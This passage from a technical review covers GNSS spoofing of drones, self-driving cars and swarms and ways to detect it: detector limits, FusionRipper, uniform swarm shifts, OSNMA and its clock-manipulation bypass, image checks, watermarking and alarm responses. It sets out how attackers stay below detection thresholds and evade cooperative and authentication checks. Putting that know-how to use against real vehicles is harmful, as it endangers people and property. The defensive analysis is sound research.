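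### How far a stealthy attack can go

A stealthy attack keeps the detector's readings within their normal range. The victim can still limit the damage, because staying below the detection threshold restricts how fast the attacker can move the estimate.

An attacker who can predict the filter's calculations and choose every satellite position reading exactly, noise included, can hold the innovation just under 7.7 metres every second without failing the single-reading test. The filter adds a fifth of the innovation to its estimate each time, so the estimate moves by about 1.5 metres per second, or 460 metres in five minutes, without triggering an alarm.

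Against CUSUM, the innovations over *n* readings can add up to no more than the threshold plus *n* allowances. If the filter's gain is *K*, the error that the attacker can cause is therefore at most

*K* (*τ* + *nb*)

With the values above, that is 0.2 × (30 + 300 × 1.5), or 96 metres in five minutes. The threshold contributes only 6 metres, and only once, while the other 90 come from the allowance, which the attacker can use at every reading. To limit a long attack more tightly, a designer must reduce the allowance, but the normal bias of uncompromised sensors restricts how small it can be.

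The limit also grows with time. Park and Yoo (2026), in *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms*, cite a 2024 proof by Khazraei, Meng and Pajic that a stealthy GPS attack can push a single vehicle arbitrarily far off course. Position is particularly vulnerable because motion sensors measure only changes in it. Wan and colleagues point out that without GPS, the uncertainty in a drone's position keeps growing. An error in the position estimate therefore remains until another source of absolute position corrects it.

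A drone that responds to an alarm by rejecting its satellite signals must rely on dead reckoning. Wan and colleagues calculate an "escape time", after which the drone's error may exceed a tolerable limit. Their proposed controller tries to fly the drone out of the spoofer's range before that time runs out.

### SAVIOR's results against stealthy attacks

Quinonez and colleagues designed their detector for the worst case. They start from the known equations of motion for a four-rotor drone or a car and learn each vehicle's mass, inertia and thrust from recorded flights. A Kalman filter uses these equations to predict each sensor reading, and a CUSUM test adds up the differences between the predicted and actual readings. Their version of the test ignores the direction of each difference, which makes it less sensitive to a small, steady drift. In the example above, the 0.18 m/s drift would raise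 the average size of the difference only from 2.4 to 2.5 metres.

The SAVIOR paper compares its detector with an earlier one by Choi and colleagues, which used a linear model and a three-second window that started afresh each time. When simple attacks added a constant error, SAVIOR detected almost all of them with a false-alarm rate below 2 percent. The earlier detector had a false-alarm rate of about 40 percent when it detected as many.

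Detection rates cannot measure protection against a stealthy attack, which by definition triggers no alarm. The team instead measured how far each detector would let an attacker move the drone in 35 seconds, for a given average time between false alarms. SAVIOR allowed much smaller deviations than the earlier detector. In a 20-second attack on the altitude reading, the drone with the earlier detector crashed, while the one with SAVIOR lost some height and returned to its assigned altitude when the attack stopped.

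These results are strong evidence that a better model and a running total reduce the harm. They do not show what happens in a longer attack, because the stealthy tests lasted at most 35 seconds and the permitted error keeps growing. SAVIOR also needs at least one sensor or motor signal that the attacker has not falsified. To work against malware, it would have to run in a part of the system the malware cannot reach. The study is six years old, but its measure, the distance an attacker can achieve in a given time at a stated rate of false alarms, is still useful.

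### Defeating sensor fusion in a self-driving car

The limits above assume a constant filter gain. In a real Kalman filter, the gain changes with the uncertainty of the filter's estimate, and an attacker can exploit the moments when that uncertainty is high.

Self-driving cars commonly combine satellite positions with motion sensors and a lidar that matches its scans to a detailed map. Many engineers believed this would practically defeat GPS spoofing, since the lidar data would outweigh a false satellite position. In *Drift with Devil*, Shen, Won and colleagues (2020) tested this on the positioning software of Baidu Apollo, a Chinese self-driving system already used in a taxi service. The software was normally accurate to about 5 centimetres and used a chi-squared test to reject outliers.

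The early results mostly supported this belief. The researchers searched for the most damaging false positions at each point in a recorded drive, yet 71 percent of these attacks moved the estimated position by less than half a metre. The car would have to be more than 90 centimetres off to leave a local road, and 2.4 metres off to enter the opposite lane. But a few attacks moved the estimate by over 2 metres, and in all of those the error grew exponentially.

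An invented example shows how this can start. Suppose the satellite position has a standard deviation of 10 centimetres and the filter's prediction has one of 5. With a threshold of 3.84, the filter accepts innovations of up to 22 centimetres and corrects its estimate by a fifth of the innovation, so one false reading can shift the estimate by at most about 4 centimetres. If poor lidar matches raise the prediction's standard deviation to 20 centimetres, the limit on accepted innovations rises to 44 centimetres and the correction rises to four-fifths, so one false reading can shift the estimate by up to 35 centimetres.

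Once the false positions have shifted the estimate far enough, the correct lidar positions look like outliers, and the filter check meant to protect the car starts to reject them. Shen and colleagues call this the take-over effect. The car's obstacle detection does not help either, because it only looks for objects in the way and relies on the positioning software to locate the lane.

The uncertain periods arise from sensor noise and flaws in the algorithms, so an attacker cannot choose when they occur. In the team's attack, FusionRipper, the attacker follows the car, adds a small false offset and waits until the car responds strongly, then increases the offset rapidly. On six recordings of real drives, with two minutes for each attack, FusionRipper produced an error large enough to send the car off the road at least 97 percent of the time, and into the opposite lane at least 91.3 percent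 of the time.

Those rates depend on the best attack settings the researchers found. With settings worked out in advance by a more realistic method, the rates fell to 84.2 and 80.7 percent. The researchers also assumed an attacker who could drive behind the car, track it precisely and control its satellite position, and they altered recorded data instead of attacking a car on the road. The study shows that sensor fusion can fail in this way, but it doesn't estimate how often someone could cause the failure in traffic, and the software may have changed in the six years since.

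Later work mostly accepted the finding and looked for defences. *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving* (2023) described FusionRipper as still the only known attack to defeat this kind of positioning, and proposed checking the car's position against the lane markings. *GPS Attack Detection and Mitigation for Safe Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared the camera's view of the lane with a precise map, and reported timely detection in a simulator and on public recordings. *Spoofing-Resilient LiDAR-GPS Factor Graph Localization with Chimera Authentication* (2023) combined lidar with a scheme that would authenticate GPS signals at intervals. All three defences add information that is hard to alter with a false satellite signal.

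According to *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026), a sophisticated spoofer can avoid such filters entirely by making the false track fit both the car's real motion and the road network. For example, if the false track runs along a parallel street at the car's true speed, the motion sensors' readings will mostly agree with it. The paper also lists Ghost Navigator, alongside FusionRipper, as an attack on sensor fusion.

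### Moving a whole swarm by the same distance

Drones that fly together can check each other's reported satellite positions by measuring the distances between them by radio. A drone whose reported position does not fit those distances stands out. This works well when an attacker spoofs one drone, but it fails when the attacker shifts every drone's reported position by the same distance in the same direction.

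Let *z*₁ and *z*₂ be two reported positions, and add the same false displacement *c* to both. The difference between them is

(*z*₁ + *c*) − (*z*₂ + *c*) = *z*₁ − *z*₂

If an attack shifts every drone's reported position by the same distance in the same direction, the distances between the reported positions don't change. Two drones 5 metres apart still report positions 5 metres apart, even if both reports are off by a kilometre. Measuring the distances between drones more precisely would not reveal the error, because those distances contain no information about where the group is.

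In simulations, Park and Yoo set a published type of cooperative detector to a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, and it flagged 1 of 60 attacks, or 1.7 percent. In another test, eight simulated drones ran ArduPilot's real estimation and control software while the false position moved at 20 centimetres per second. All eight ended up about 10 metres off course. The autopilot's built-in alarms did not go off on any drone in any of the 20 runs.

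In a separate run with one drone, the built-in check did react when the spoofing stopped abruptly. By then, the drone's estimated position was far from its true position, so the genuine signal appeared faulty. An operator who saw only that alarm could easily misjudge when the drone's position had been false.

The autopilot's data did contain evidence of the attack. Park and Yoo wrote a separate monitor that smoothed each drone's innovations over time and ran it on the recorded flights. It caught all 20 attacks at every speed from 2 to 20 centimetres per second and raised a false alarm on 1 of 10 normal flights. In a further series of slower attacks, it caught all 10 at 1 centimetre per second, but only 1 of 10 at 0.5 centimetres per second and 1 of 10 at 0.25, which is no better than its false-alarm rate.

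It still did far better than the worked example above suggests, where a drift of 18 centimetres per second took 100 seconds to detect. The simulation probably explains part of the difference, since simulated sensor errors tend to be smaller and more regular than those of a cheap drone in gusty weather. Ten normal flights are also too few to establish a false-alarm rate.

An independent position reference, such as a camera that recognises known landmarks, makes the shared displacement visible, but the reference can drift too. Park and Yoo work out the slowest steady attack that their detector could catch. If the reference may drift by *γ* centimetres per second during a flight of length *T*, the detector must tolerate a discrepancy of *γT*. In the worst case the reference drifts in the same direction as the attack and hides another *γT* of it. An attack that starts at time *t*ₛ therefore has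 to build up more than 2*γT* in the time remaining, which requires a speed above

*v* = 2*γ* / (1 − *t*ₛ/*T*)

For an attack that started a quarter of the way through the flight, the formula predicted a detection limit of 2.67*γ*, and the simulations gave 2.66*γ* plus 1.3 centimetres per second for noise. If the reference drifts at 1 centimetre per second, an attack slower than about 4 centimetres per second goes undetected and could move the swarm about 2.4 metres in an 80-second flight.

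A running total such as CUSUM can improve on this by detecting when the discrepancy starts to grow faster. In the simulations, it detected the start of attacks that the simpler check missed completely. It cannot detect the start of an attack that begins together with the drift and has the same shape, because there is then no change to find. An attacker can also delay detection by varying the speed. One simulated attacker made most of the movement later, which delayed detection from 6 seconds to 33.

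An alarm does not show where the drones really are, so Park and Yoo also recovered their true positions by giving four of the eight drones an independent reference and using the measured distances to locate the other four. This reduced the position error for the drones without a reference from about 10 metres to 0.39 metres. The method fails if the attacker controls half or more of the references.

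Moving a large swarm so uniformly would be difficult. According to Park and Yoo, a single transmitter can exactly preserve the formation of at most nine receivers, so a larger swarm would need several transmitters, as in the system that Tibaldo and colleagues tested on the bench. That system's errors would not necessarily be large enough to detect. Scaled down to drones 5 metres apart, the measured errors came to millimetres, and the distance check began to detect them only when Park and Yoo made them about 500 times larger. Park and Yoo tested this only in simulation, without radio signals or real drones.

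### Learned detectors and attackers who adapt

A detector trained on examples can pick up more complicated patterns than a fixed test, which looks for one kind of irregularity. In *Learning-based Detection of GPS Spoofing Attack for Quadrotors*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) feed the innovations from a Kalman filter to a transformer, a type of neural network suited to sequences. They score detectors by F1, which combines the share of alarms that are real with the share of attacks detected and has a maximum of 1. Their detector scored between 0.91 and 0.94, compared with 0.64 to 0.76 for CUSUM.

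The test conditions favoured a learned detector because the noise did not follow the bell curve that the classical tests assume. This advantage is fair, since real noise often does not follow it either. But the attacks came from preset models and did not adapt to the detector. The scores are evidence that the network recognises the kinds of attack tested, but they do not measure how well it would detect one designed to evade it.

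Uludag and colleagues provide a rough comparison of the two situations. They trained two detectors on a public set of drone motion data, and the detectors were 100 and 97.3 percent accurate on its recorded spoofing and jamming. The team's forged motion readings then deceived the same detectors about 80 percent of the time when only one sensor was false.

The detector with the perfect score was trained on both normal flight and attacks. It missed every forgery that involved two or more gyroscope readings generated together. The other detector was trained only on normal flight and was more robust in most of the tests with several false sensors. It missed about 5 percent of forgeries when the attacker falsified two of the accelerometer readings separately, and about 23 percent when the attacker generated them together. A detector trained on known attacks may learn to recognise those attacks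 rather than normal flight, so a perfect score on recordings can be a poor reason to choose it.

A determined attacker could make stronger forgeries than these, because the network learned to imitate normal data and did not train against the detectors. But the forgeries only had to look normal, and did not have to move a drone anywhere. An attacker who wants to steer the drone must also fit the false readings to its physics, which should leave more for a detector to find.

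Neither study measured how far an adaptive attacker could push a vehicle before the learned detector raised an alarm, although Quinonez and colleagues did measure this for SAVIOR. This gap is common. *Neutralization of IMU-Based GPS Spoofing Detection using external IMU sensor* (2025) observes that most research on GPS attacks ignores detection and that attempts to sustain an attack while evading detection are rare.

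## Independent evidence that exposes false data

A second source exposes false data only if the same attack cannot falsify it too. A map on an operator's tablet and another on a wall screen count as one source if both plot the drone's position from the same satellite receiver, because they will agree even when that position is wrong. A camera that recognises the ground below the drone is a second source, because a false satellite signal does not change how the ground looks.

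Whether two sources are independent depends on the attack. A drone's video is good evidence against a spoofed satellite position, but malware on the flight computer could alter both the video and the position before the drone transmits them. For each pair of sources, a designer has to work out whether one action by an adversary could falsify both.

Independent sources are easy to overcount. A receiver that uses GPS, Galileo and two other satellite systems may not have four independent sources, because, as Tibaldo and colleagues point out, commercial signal generators can imitate several systems. The autopilot's state estimate is not independent of the satellite receiver either, because the filter that produces it already uses satellite readings. In Park and Yoo's swarm simulations, detection fell from 100 percent to 17 percent when the supposedly independent position references had a 10 percent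 rate of common failures.

### Checks on the satellite signal

A receiver can look for physical signs of spoofing before it calculates a position. The table compares four checks.

| Check | What it measures | What it can catch | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Strength of the incoming signals | Noise, and false signals much stronger than the real ones | False signals only slightly stronger | A simple meter |
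| Second copy | Weaker signals beside the strongest one | A takeover in which the real signals still arrive | Real signals buried under noise | A special receiver |
| Direction | Where each signal comes from | One transmitter imitating many satellites | Transmitters in line with the satellites | Extra antennas and processing |
| Several receivers | Distances between calculated positions | One transmitter reaching all the receivers | Several synchronised transmitters | Extra receivers, spaced well apart |

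An ordinary receiver follows only the strongest signal from each satellite. Davidovich, Nassi and Elovici (2022), in *VISAS*, describe an earlier design, SPREE, that also tracks the weaker signals and inspects the navigation messages. They say its main disadvantage is that a drone would have to carry external hardware.

Direction is harder to forge than power. Suppose a vehicle has two antennas a distance *d* apart, and a signal arrives at an angle *θ* to the line between them. The signal travels farther to one antenna than to the other by

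*d* cos *θ*

If a receiver has two antennas 10 centimetres apart, signals from satellites at 30, 60 and 90 degrees to the line between them travel 8.7, 5 and 0 centimetres farther to one antenna than to the other. A single spoofing transmitter at 60 degrees produces the same 5-centimetre difference for every satellite it imitates. The receiver can therefore detect the attack by checking whether the differences are all the same, without knowing its own position.

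The transmitters that Tibaldo and colleagues propose would largely defeat this check, because each one is on the line between its satellite and the reference point. If a transmitter is 5 kilometres away, a receiver 100 metres to the side of the reference point gets the signal from about 1 degree off the correct direction. For a receiver 1,000 metres to the side, the error is about 11 degrees, which is much easier to detect. A ship has room for the antennas. Sharifi and colleagues, who discuss antenna arrays as a defence against jamming, consider them unsuitable for small drones because of their size, weight and power use.

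Fixed receivers on the ground can be used to check for false signals that could mislead a drone, and airports and large industrial sites often have them already. Each receiver has a surveyed position, which the site can compare with the position calculated from the signals. Tibaldo and colleagues argue that their attack could shift the calculated positions of all of a site's receivers while preserving the distances between them, but the site would still notice if every receiver appeared to be 100 metres from its surveyed position. This check protects a drone only if the false signal also reaches the ground receivers, and a narrow beam aimed at the drone might not.

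### Dead reckoning

Dead reckoning needs no radio signal, but its errors accumulate because it adds up accelerations to get speed, and speeds to get distance. A constant accelerometer error *b* grows into a position error of

½ *bt*²

after *t* seconds. With an error of 0.01 metres per second squared, the position is wrong by half a metre after 10 seconds, 18 metres after a minute and 450 metres after five minutes. Real sensors have other errors too, but this is enough to explain why dead reckoning easily exposes a sudden 50-metre jump and may miss the same shift spread over five minutes.

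The comparison must also start from a position recorded before the attack, and the satellite readings must not correct that position along the way. Otherwise the false signal gradually enters both sides of the comparison. The White Sands helicopter's altimeter failed to prevent the descent for a similar reason.

Nearly every drone already carries motion sensors, so the check costs little. Davidovich and colleagues describe a method that uses gyroscopes to verify positions from satellite navigation, and note that it raises false alarms, misses some spoofing, and needs calibration in advance. More accurate motion sensors would keep the check useful for longer, but they cost more.

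### Comparing camera images

A drone's camera can test the position reported by satellite navigation in two ways. Comparing each image with earlier frames measures how far the drone has moved, and comparing it with a map can reveal where the drone is.

VISAS, the method that Davidovich and colleagues propose, checks a drone's satellite position by comparing camera frames with earlier ones. The software saves one frame a second, together with the satellite position at that moment, and scores how closely each frame matches the first. The score falls as the drone flies away and less of the original scene remains in view. After a few frames, the software fits a straight line relating the score to the distance travelled according to the satellite receiver. It uses this line to predict the distance for the next frames, and raises an alarm if the prediction differs from the satellite distance by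 more than a threshold. Once the original scene is out of view, the software starts again with a new first frame.

For a simulated flight 50 metres above Manhattan, the line was

distance = 96.1 − 0.963 × score

A score of 80 implies the drone has moved about 19 metres. If the satellite positions imply 30 metres, the 11-metre gap is a reason to suspect the satellite data.

The simulator used images from Google Earth. Over a Manhattan neighbourhood, at 5 metres per second, the average error ranged from 2.4 metres at an altitude of 50 metres to 4.1 metres at 200 metres. The method was ineffective over the lake in Central Park, where consecutive frames look much alike. It still worked when the team darkened the city images to 25 percent of their original light, but became much less accurate at 10 percent.

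The team then flew a DJI Mavic 2 Pro over two urban areas at about 4 km/h and analysed nearly 11,000 frames afterwards on a computer. They report results for 50 and 100 metres, although they write that regulations limited their flights to 50 metres. They conclude that VISAS can detect any attack that places the drone 1 to 4 metres from its true position, or 2.5 metres on average.

The evidence does not fully support that conclusion. The team did not spoof the drone, so they measured the method's errors on genuine data, not how often it would miss an attack. Those errors reached 6 metres at the lower altitude and 5 metres at the higher one, so a threshold of 1 metre would cause false alarms. The team found the fewest false alarms with thresholds of 4 and 3.5 metres. The flights are reasonable evidence that the method can expose errors larger than about 6 metres over a city in adequate light.

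The design also has weaknesses that the flights did not test. VISAS compares distances but not directions, so if the drone flies 20 metres north and the satellite position moves 20 metres east, the distances agree. A constant error in position would also go undetected, because it does not change the distance between frames. Since the software calibrates its line with satellite readings from the same flight, a false speed that began before the calibration could distort the line and then match its predictions.

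VISAS needs no extra hardware or map, and it can run on the drone or at the ground station. The ground station would be the better place if the drone's software might be compromised, but it receives the video and position over the same link. Davidovich and colleagues assume that an attacker cannot falsify the video, which is reasonable if the attacker controls only a satellite-signal transmitter.

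Matching images with a map can expose a constant error, because the map supplies an absolute position. Davidovich and colleagues describe an earlier system that uses a neural network to compare the drone's view with satellite pictures of where it is supposed to be. Someone must prepare the pictures for every point on the route before the flight, which is practical for regular inspections of the same pylons but less so for a search over unfamiliar country.

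Newer image-matching results are more precise, but they come from simulations. In five of Park and Yoo's swarm simulations, the independent reference came from cameras that recognised landmarks in computer-generated images. The drones without a camera had a median error of 7.1 centimetres. The camera was accurate to about 6 centimetres within a range of about 4 metres, but its error grew rapidly once the drone left the area the landmarks covered. Computer-generated images also lack much of what makes real landmarks hard to recognise, such as snow, shadows and new buildings.

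### Authenticating satellite signals

Authentication makes satellite data hard to forge. Galileo does this with Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA), which *Practical Spoofing Attacks against Galileo OSNMA with Time-Synchronization Manipulation* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes as the only such service in operation.

Galileo cannot give every receiver a secret key, because anyone could buy a receiver, extract the key and use it to forge messages. OSNMA solves this by publishing each key only after its use. In the ordinary case, the process takes three blocks of 30 seconds:

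1. The satellite broadcasts its orbit and clock data.
2. It broadcasts a tag, a short code calculated from that data and a key that is still secret.
3. It broadcasts the key. The receiver recalculates the tag and accepts the data if the two tags match.

By the time a forger has the key, receivers no longer accept new tags made with it. A random guess at a tag would succeed about once in a trillion attempts, because the service requires at least 40 matching bits.

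The receiver must also check that the key is genuine. Galileo's operators generate a chain of keys by starting with a random one and repeatedly applying a function that is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. They sign the last key in the chain and release the others in reverse order. A receiver can check a newly released key by applying the function repeatedly until it produces the signed key, but nobody can use the released keys to calculate the next one.

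This works only if the receiver can tell a current message from an old one. It therefore compares the time in the signal with its own clock:

|*t*(clock) − *t*(signal)| < *B*

where *B* is the permitted difference, typically 30 seconds. If an attacker broadcasts an hour-old recording, the difference is 3,600 seconds and the receiver rejects it.

OSNMA became operational on 24 July 2025. According to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026), all trucks and buses newly registered in the EU since December 2025 must carry an OSNMA-enabled tachograph, which records driving times. Manufacturers have also built OSNMA into timing receivers and a chip for small devices. The European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Service Definition Document (SDD)* (2025) restricts the service to uses that do not affect human safety,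 unless a certified system complements it, and does not guarantee that a receiver's calculated position is authentic.

OSNMA authenticates only the contents of satellite signals, but a receiver also uses their arrival times to calculate its position. An attacker who retransmits a genuine signal 100 nanoseconds late adds 30 metres to the measured distance without altering any authenticated data. The clock comparison has a 30-second limit, so it cannot detect such a short delay. Tibaldo and colleagues cite an attack that bypassed OSNMA by delaying different satellites' signals by different amounts.

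Wang and colleagues found a way to use much older signals. The time comparison shows only that the clock and the signal match, so an attacker who can falsify both can make them match at the wrong time. Some receivers set their clocks from an internet time server without verifying the reply, which lets an attacker falsify the clock. The attacker can then replay an old recording or forge new messages with keys that Galileo has since published. Both kinds of signal passed authentication on two commercial and two software receivers. The attack can set the receiver only to a time in the past, so a protected clock that keeps reasonably good time would expose it. OSNMA therefore also depends on the clock as an independent source.

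Galileo's planned Signal Authentication Service would protect the distance measurement too, by encrypting the ranging signal. On 16 September 2026, five satellites broadcast the encrypted signal for two hours, and receivers in Norway and the Netherlands used it to calculate their positions, according to ESA's *Galileo's first civil authenticated position fix under spoofing conditions*. The Norwegian site was hosting an annual event where the authorities deliberately broadcast jamming and spoofing signals. Validation of the service is due in 2027. Encryption should make it much harder to fabricate a signal or to delay each satellite's signal separately. An attacker could still relay all the signals together without a key, so an independent clock or position source would still be useful.

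GPS has no equivalent in regular service. Its counterpart, Chimera, also relies on delayed keys (Scott, 2025, *Four Pillars of Modernization*), and The Cipher Brief reports that it is designed to authenticate both the orbit data and the distance measurement. AFRL, the US Air Force's research laboratory, included Chimera on NTS-3, an experimental satellite whose launch was reported in August 2025 (Albon, 2025, *Space Force launches satellite to explore new GPS technology*). In March 2025, the Space Force was still considering how to bring the satellite's technology into GPS production (Albon, 2025, *Launch delays hamper near-term impact of GPS experimentation program*). *GPS Operations / Modernization Update* (Mediate, 2026), an official briefing from April 2026, lists only the oldest civilian signal as fully operational, and that signal carries no authentication. Galileo may partly fill the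 gap, because the European GNSS Service Centre expects a later version of OSNMA to authenticate GPS orbit and clock data as well.

### Finding the true position when sources disagree

Two independent position sources can reveal an attack, but they cannot always show which source is false. If the satellite receiver puts the drone 90 metres north and the camera puts it 40 metres north, either could be wrong. Secure state estimation is the study of how to recover a system's true state when an adversary controls an unknown subset of its sensors.

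Suppose the drone is actually 40 metres north, and every uncompromised source is accurate to within a metre. The attacker coordinates the false readings to agree with each other. A simple estimate of the position is the median, the middle reading when all are in order.

| Sources | False | Readings in metres north | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 40, 41, 90 | 41 |
| 3 | 2 | 40, 90, 91 | 90 |
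| 5 | 2 | 39, 40, 41, 90, 91 | 41 |
| 5 | 3 | 39, 40, 90, 91, 92 | 90 |

With three sources the median tolerates one false reading, and with five it tolerates two. In general, 2*q* + 1 sources tolerate *q* false readings. At least *q* + 1 readings are then genuine, and only *q* readings lie on each side of the median, so the median must fall within the range of the genuine readings. Its error is therefore no larger than the largest error among them, however extreme the false readings are.

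No algorithm can recover the true value from the readings alone if an attacker controls half the sources. If two of four sources put the drone at 40 metres and the other two put it at 90, the attacker might have falsified either pair, and the readings would be the same in both cases. Detecting that something is wrong is easier, because a single uncompromised source that contradicts the others is enough.

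The limit assumes that each source measures the full position. Many sensors measure only part of the state, so the number of sensors can overstate the system's redundancy. A drone with five sensors for horizontal position and one for altitude has no redundancy in altitude, so an attacker who falsifies the altitude sensor controls the altitude estimate. To recover from any *q* false sensors, the system must be able to determine the whole state after losing any 2*q* sensors. Three full position sources meet this condition for one false source, because removing any two leaves one that gives a position. Sensors that measure speed or angles can contribute if the estimator combines their readings over time with a model of the vehicle's motion.

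When the sensors measure different things, the median no longer applies, and finding the false sensors can take a lot of computation. A direct method tries every possible group of false sensors and picks the one whose removal leaves consistent readings. Five sensors with two false ones give only 10 groups to try, but 20 sensors with nine false ones give 167,960.

The main practical difficulty is finding enough independent sources. Three satellite receivers on one drone count as one source, and a small drone may have only a satellite receiver, a camera and motion sensors, which drift. Park and Yoo found that adding reliable references to their simulated swarm lowered the slowest detectable false drift from 10 to 6 centimetres per second. An idealised detector that knew which references were reliable could detect a drift of 2 centimetres per second, but the realistic detector could identify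 the reliable references only if they were in the majority.

### Secret test commands

The comparisons so far assume that the readings reach the software intact. Detecting false telemetry requires evidence that the report describes what the vehicle is doing now. Physical watermarking provides this evidence by adding small random changes to the commands and checking that their effects appear in the report.

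Suppose the ground station nudges a drone left or right at random, changing its sideways speed by 0.2 metres per second each time. Let *w* be +1 for a nudge to the right and −1 for a nudge to the left. If the report is genuine, the reported sideways speed is

*y* = 0.2*w* + noise

The ground station multiplies each reported speed by the matching *w* and averages the results. Since *w*² is always 1, the average for genuine reports settles near 0.2. The movements in a recording are unrelated to the current nudges, so the average settles near zero.

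If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 metres per second, the average of 100 independent readings has a standard error of 0.05. An alarm threshold of 0.1, halfway between the two cases, is two standard errors from each, which gives a false-alarm rate of about 2 percent and a miss rate only slightly higher. Halving the size of the nudges would save energy and disturb the drone's photographs less, but the test would need four times as many readings to keep the same error rates.

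The test works only if the nudges are unpredictable and the attacker cannot reproduce their effects. An attacker who replaces the telemetry without seeing the commands will probably fail it, but Smith's covert attacker passes. Malware on the flight computer can also pass, because it receives every nudge as a command and, with a good enough model of the drone, can falsely report the expected movement.

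A similar test can expose false satellite signals. Tibaldo and colleagues describe a proposal by Sathaye and colleagues in which the drone makes a sudden, unpredictable movement and compares its satellite position with readings from its motion sensors. To pass, an attacker with one transmitter has to notice the movement and adjust the signals almost at once. Tibaldo and colleagues' own attack passes without any adjustment.

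### Verifying the vehicle's software

An operator who suspects malware can use remote attestation to check which software the vehicle is running. The ground station sends a random number. A protected component on the vehicle calculates a fingerprint of the installed software, which changes if anyone alters even one bit, and signs the fingerprint together with the random number. The ground station verifies the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the approved version. The random number prevents an attacker from replaying a response recorded before the infection.

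The component that calculates the flight software's fingerprint has to be separate from that software. Otherwise, malware could store a copy of the correct fingerprint and send that. The extra component adds cost, and the operator needs an up-to-date list of approved software versions for every model in the fleet.

Attestation can detect modified firmware, but a vehicle that passes the check can still send false telemetry. Unmodified software reports a false position if it receives a false satellite signal. Malware may also escape detection by running only in temporary memory that the check does not cover, or by infecting the vehicle after the check. Frequent checks reduce the time that a later infection can go undetected, but they take processing time that the flight controller may need. Attestation is therefore most useful before take-off, when a failed check only delays the flight.

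### Tracking the vehicle from outside

An outside observer does not need to trust any of the vehicle's hardware. Radar measures an object's distance and direction from its echo, so neither a false satellite signal nor malware on the drone can change the result. If the map shows the drone beside a pylon but radar detects it 300 metres from the pylon, the operator has strong evidence of a false report, even if every message is correctly authenticated.

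Radar can miss small errors in a drone's reported position. If the radar's direction measurement is off by half a degree, its estimate of the drone's position is off by about 44 metres sideways at a distance of 5 kilometres, so a drone 10 metres from its reported position would look normal. Small drones also return weak echoes that resemble those of birds, and buildings or hills can hide them. Radar is expensive for one inspection drone, but an airport or a port can spread the cost across many vehicles.

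Several ground receivers in different places can locate a drone by comparing when each one receives the same radio transmission from it. This works even if the position reported in the message is false, but the drone has to keep transmitting, and an attacker could send the drone's messages from somewhere else.

An outside observer must keep its own measurement of a vehicle's position separate from the position the vehicle reports. Tracking software that merges radar echoes with reported positions may shift the displayed track towards a false reported position. Broadcasts from ships, aircraft and small drones can't replace an independent measurement, because the positions they contain may be false.

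Nearby vehicles can also act as observers. Davidovich and colleagues describe DIAT, a system in which drones check one another's sensor data. They note that it depends on secure communication between the drones. The group can detect a position shift common to all its members only if at least one of them also has an absolute position from another source.

### What to do after an alarm

A vehicle that stops using a sensor must still control its motion, and an aircraft cannot switch off in flight. After a spoofing alarm, it can use the usual responses to a lost command link, such as hovering, returning home or landing, but some of these rely on the sensor in doubt.

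| Response | What it requires | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Continue on other sensors | Another accurate position source | Dead reckoning drifts until the vehicle is lost |
| Hover | A measurement of speed over the ground | The drone drifts with the wind |
| Return home | A trustworthy position | False signals lead the drone somewhere else |
| Land at once | Clear ground below | The drone comes down on a road, in water or near the attacker |
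| Hand over to the operator | A working link and independent evidence | The operator steers by the same false data |

Returning home is a poor default after an alarm about satellite positioning, because most small drones use satellite positioning to find home. Hovering can fail for the same reason. A drone that keeps itself level but cannot measure its speed over the ground may drift at nearly the speed of the wind, or up to 180 metres in a minute in a wind of 3 metres per second. A downward camera can prevent this if there is enough light and the ground has enough visible texture.

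Other vehicles have different options. A car can usually stop, although stopping in a fast lane is dangerous. A ship can slow down and move farther from shallow water, but it takes time to stop. A fixed-wing aircraft has to keep flying, so it needs a backup that can guide it to a landing.

The response to an alarm also has to be tolerable when the alarm is false. Suppose attackers target one flight in 10,000, and a detector catches 99 percent of attacks but raises a false alarm on one normal flight in 1,000. In 10,000 flights, it raises about 10 false alarms and one true one. If every alarm causes a forced landing, the operator will have about 10 unnecessary landings for each attack, and some of those landings may do more harm than the attack would have.

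If a drone lands when its detector raises an alarm, an attacker can force it down by triggering the alarm on purpose. A crude false signal may be enough, so the attacker no longer needs a careful takeover. Sharifi and colleagues report demonstrations in which modest interference forced commercial drones into their emergency modes. Making the detector more sensitive can make this attack easier, even if the detector works as intended.

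The drone can reduce the risk by starting with responses that cause little disruption and are easy to reverse. It could give the satellite receiver less weight, slow down, move away from obstacles and check its position against the camera images. It would land only if independent evidence confirmed the error or if it could no longer navigate safely. Waiting for confirmation gives a real attacker more time, so the permitted delay should depend on how quickly the remaining sensors drift and how close the nearest hazard is.

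The vehicle also needs a rule for when to resume using the sensor. It is safer to require that the sensor's readings match a recognised landmark or a radar track, since the false signal could not have altered either. A match with the vehicle's own state estimate is not enough, because the attack may already have shifted that estimate.

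## How well drone operators detect false positions

An operator can check a drone's reported position by comparing its live video with the map. If the map shows the drone above a motorway junction but the video shows a harbour, the position is probably false. Software can make the same comparison, but an operator who already has the map and the video on screen needs no new equipment. Zhu, Elfar and colleagues (2018), in *Human augmentation of UAV cyber-attack detection*, measured how often people get this check right.

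### The Duke experiment

The Duke University team used RESCHU-SA, a simulator in which one person supervises several drones. Participants sent the drones to targets, steered them around hazards and, when a drone arrived, counted the road intersections in its video. Meanwhile, they had to deal with warnings that a drone might be under a spoofing attack.

The 36 participants were 19 to 34 years old, and half of them had little experience of video games. None had formal training in detecting attacks. After a tutorial and 18 minutes of practice, each completed two 18-minute sessions, one with a lighter task load and the other with a heavier load. The order of the sessions varied between participants.

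| | Lighter session | Heavier session |
|---|---|---|
| Drones | 3 | 6 |
| Targets | 6 | 9 |
| Warnings of an attack | 6 | 9 |
| False warnings among them | 3 | 4 |

When an attack began, the drone turned 30 to 60 degrees off course while the map showed a false position. The warning followed 10 to 20 seconds later. To check the warning, participants opened the drone's camera view, found something recognisable, such as an unusual junction, and looked for it on the map at the reported position. The direction of movement also helped. If the map shows a drone flying along a road, the video should not show it crossing the road. Participants could also send the drone towards an area that was easier to recognise.

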